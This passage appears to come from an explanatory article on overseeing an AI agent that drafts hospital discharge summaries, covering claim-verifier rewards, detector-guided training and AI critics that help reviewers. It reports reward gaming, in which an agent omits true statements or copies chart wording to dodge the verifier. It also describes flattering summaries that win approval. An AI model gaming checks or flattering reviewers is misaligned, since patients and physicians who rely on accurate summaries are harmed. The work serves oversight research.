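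This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it concerns a chatbot, not an agent that drafts documents for experts. A physician has professional reasons to reject a flattering or false summary, and a ChatGPT user may not. But a hospital could easily make the same choice if approval had risen by 12 points and one auditor had a vague worry about the medication lists.

### Rewarding claims that the chart supports

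Accuracy can also enter the reward directly, as long as the audit stays separate. Software splits the draft into individual claims and finds the relevant passages in the chart. A verifier, usually a language model, then decides whether those passages support each claim. If $a(x,y)$ is the predicted approval, $u(x,y)$ the number of unsupported claims and $\lambda$ the penalty for each one, the reward could be

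$$r(x,y) = a(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y).$$

Draft A has a predicted approval of 6 and Draft B has 5. If the verifier rejects only the lisinopril line in Draft A, any penalty above 1 ranks Draft B higher. Basing the penalty on the number of unsupported claims is safer than basing it on their share of all claims, because an agent could lower the share by adding trivial true statements.

Leung and colleagues tested how well models check citations in a benchmark from July 2026. They took a long report on 25 topics, from black holes to sourdough, and corrupted about 60% of its cited claims. Eight models then judged 624 claim-citation pairs on whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

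The models' F1 scores for judging whether claims were supported ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted claims that were supported) and recall (the share of supported claims that the model accepted). The confidence intervals all overlapped, so no model was clearly best. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

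The models rarely accepted corrupted claims. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits and nearly all of the negations. They more often erred by rejecting claims that the source supported, at rates from 18% to 47% depending on the model. The models at the two ends of that range had similar F1 scores. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of supported claims and accepted about 14% of unsupported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% and accepted only about 2%.

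The stricter model could do more harm in training. With $\lambda$ at 1.5, each true claim would lower the agent's reward by an average of 0.7 points under GPT-OSS-120B and 0.27 under GPT-5.4-mini. The agent could raise its reward by omitting true statements, or by copying the chart's wording so closely that the verifier flags nothing.

Mistaken rejections also outnumber correct ones when most claims are true. Suppose a summary makes 40 claims and 38 are correct. At the benchmark's error rates, GPT-5.4-mini would reject about seven of the correct claims and one or two of the wrong ones, so about 80% of its rejections would be mistaken. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI company with 21 automatic evaluators. When real failures are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones and overwhelms the analysts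 reading the reports. The company reduced false alarms partly by passing an output if any one judge approved it. It also kept a set of severe failures to check that the evaluators still caught them.

The benchmark's error rates may not carry over to hospital charts. All the pairs came from one document. Six models produced the initial labels, and two of them were among the eight models tested, although a person reviewed every label. Only 18% of claims were labeled as supported, even though about 40% had been left unedited, so either many of the unedited claims also had poor citations or the labels were strict. A hospital should measure both error rates on its own drafts before choosing a verifier.

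The verifier should also have to quote the passage it relies on, and software should confirm that the quotation appears in the source. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from documents and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of 40 swapped entries. It cited page numbers to support the swapped entries.

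### Clinical summaries trained with a hallucination detector

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, May 2026) showed that an imperfect checker can still be useful for training. Models wrote discharge instructions from the account of a patient's hospital stay. A detector flagged statements that the account didn't support, and the models revised their text up to a set number of times. The researchers then used DPO to train the models to prefer each revised text to its original, so no person had to label the pairs.

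Clinicians counted the unsupported or wrong statements in each text without knowing which model had written it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below, and higher ratings are better.

| Method | Unsupported or wrong statements | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' own texts | 57 | 3.03 | 4.53 |
| Revised with a detector, no training | 22 | 4.13 | 4.53 |
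| DPO on pairs made with a detector | 15 | 4.40 | 4.05 |

Training on clinicians' texts nearly doubled the errors. It also made the writing more fluent, which would probably please a hurried reviewer. The clinicians may have included details that weren't in the account, as happened with ungrounded edits. Revision without a detector left 31 errors, so the detector's reports, rather than the second attempt, seem to have reduced the errors.

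DPO helped most with invented content. Unsupported medical conditions fell from eight to three, and unsupported medications from one to none. But statements that contradicted the account stayed at eight. A summary that lists lisinopril as continued after the team stopped it is a contradiction, so DPO might not have corrected Draft A. Using the same detector to revise summaries during drafting left only one contradiction, and it is unclear why DPO training did not produce a similar reduction.

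The counts are small, and the gains varied between models. Errors fell from 26 to 13 in a smaller Llama model but only from 15 to 13 in Gemma-3-4B, and only one clinician counted the errors for these two models. Seethakantha and colleagues also warn that the detector's errors limit what the agent can learn from it.

### What claim checks miss

If the lisinopril line were removed from Draft A, every remaining statement would pass the accuracy check, but the draft would still omit the nodule. A separate search of the chart for missing findings could catch the omission, but someone must decide which findings a summary has to include.

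A summary can also mislead through emphasis, even if every statement in it is true. It could describe the pneumonia for two pages and mention "9 mm nodule, rescan three months" in the middle of a paragraph on normal results. The family doctor might never read that line, though the verifier would accept the summary.

The chart may be wrong or out of date. A verifier that accepts any supporting passage would approve Draft A's medication line because the admission list supports it. The hospital has to specify which source takes priority, such as the discharge orders for medication. This rule would not help if a physician had entered the wrong dose in the orders. An auditor might notice that the dose is implausible, but checking only for support would not reveal the error.

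### AI critics that point reviewers to errors

A language model can also act as a critic that helps the physician review the draft, instead of scoring it. The critic reads the draft and its sources and lists possible errors for the physician to check. If the critic is accurate, the physician's approval would be a better guide to the draft's accuracy.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and asked others to find faults in them. Reviewers who saw eight model-written criticisms found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted reviewers. Most of the model's criticisms concerned missing content, which reviewers of discharge summaries need the most help finding.

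The critic also made people rate model-written summaries more harshly, lowering their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. If a hospital introduced a critic halfway through the year, its ratings would drop even if the drafts hadn't changed.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) used RLHF to train a model to critique answers. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code, and the critic caught substantially more of them than other contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious. Without a critic, second reviewers gave only 6% of the answers first called flawless a rating low enough to indicate a serious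 problem. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged.

The critic invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. People working with the critic made fewer of these errors than it did alone, but more than people working without it. Longer lists of criticisms caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers could not say which balance would be best for training. They also note that planted bugs differ from natural ones, which is another reason for a hospital to plant errors its own agent has made.

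More recent work confirms that models find faults easily but often find the wrong ones. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed flawed claims, and a researcher checked 100 reviews by hand. Every review contained some criticism, but 56 of them missed the flaw. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in research papers, and two models caught only a small fraction of them. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught, so the critic's instructions are worth testing.

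Some apparent false alarms are real errors of another kind. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, a judge flagged 25 answers that had avoided a planted false claim. On inspection, 22 contained a different error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. A hospital that tests a critic with planted errors should therefore have someone check the other alarms before counting them as false.

A second critic may help if it makes different mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also excluded one set of reviews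 whose origin he couldn't confirm and describes the other same-model records as unverified.

How the critic presents its findings matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online workers judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. The workers did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the team tested what kind of help would improve the workers' judgement.

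When the workers saw only search results and quoted evidence, they were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, up from 71.3% without help. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, they did about as well as without help. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided workers on those it had judged wrongly. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority view of workers who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

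For the ward physician, this suggests displaying the radiologist's sentence about the nodule beside the draft, with no "error" label or confidence score. But the online workers were not experts, and after more practice, their unaided accuracy rose to 82.7% and the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full output with its confidence then made them less accurate. Physicians start with far more expertise, so the hospital should compare what share of planted errors reviewers catch with and without its critic, and repeat the comparison as they gain experience.
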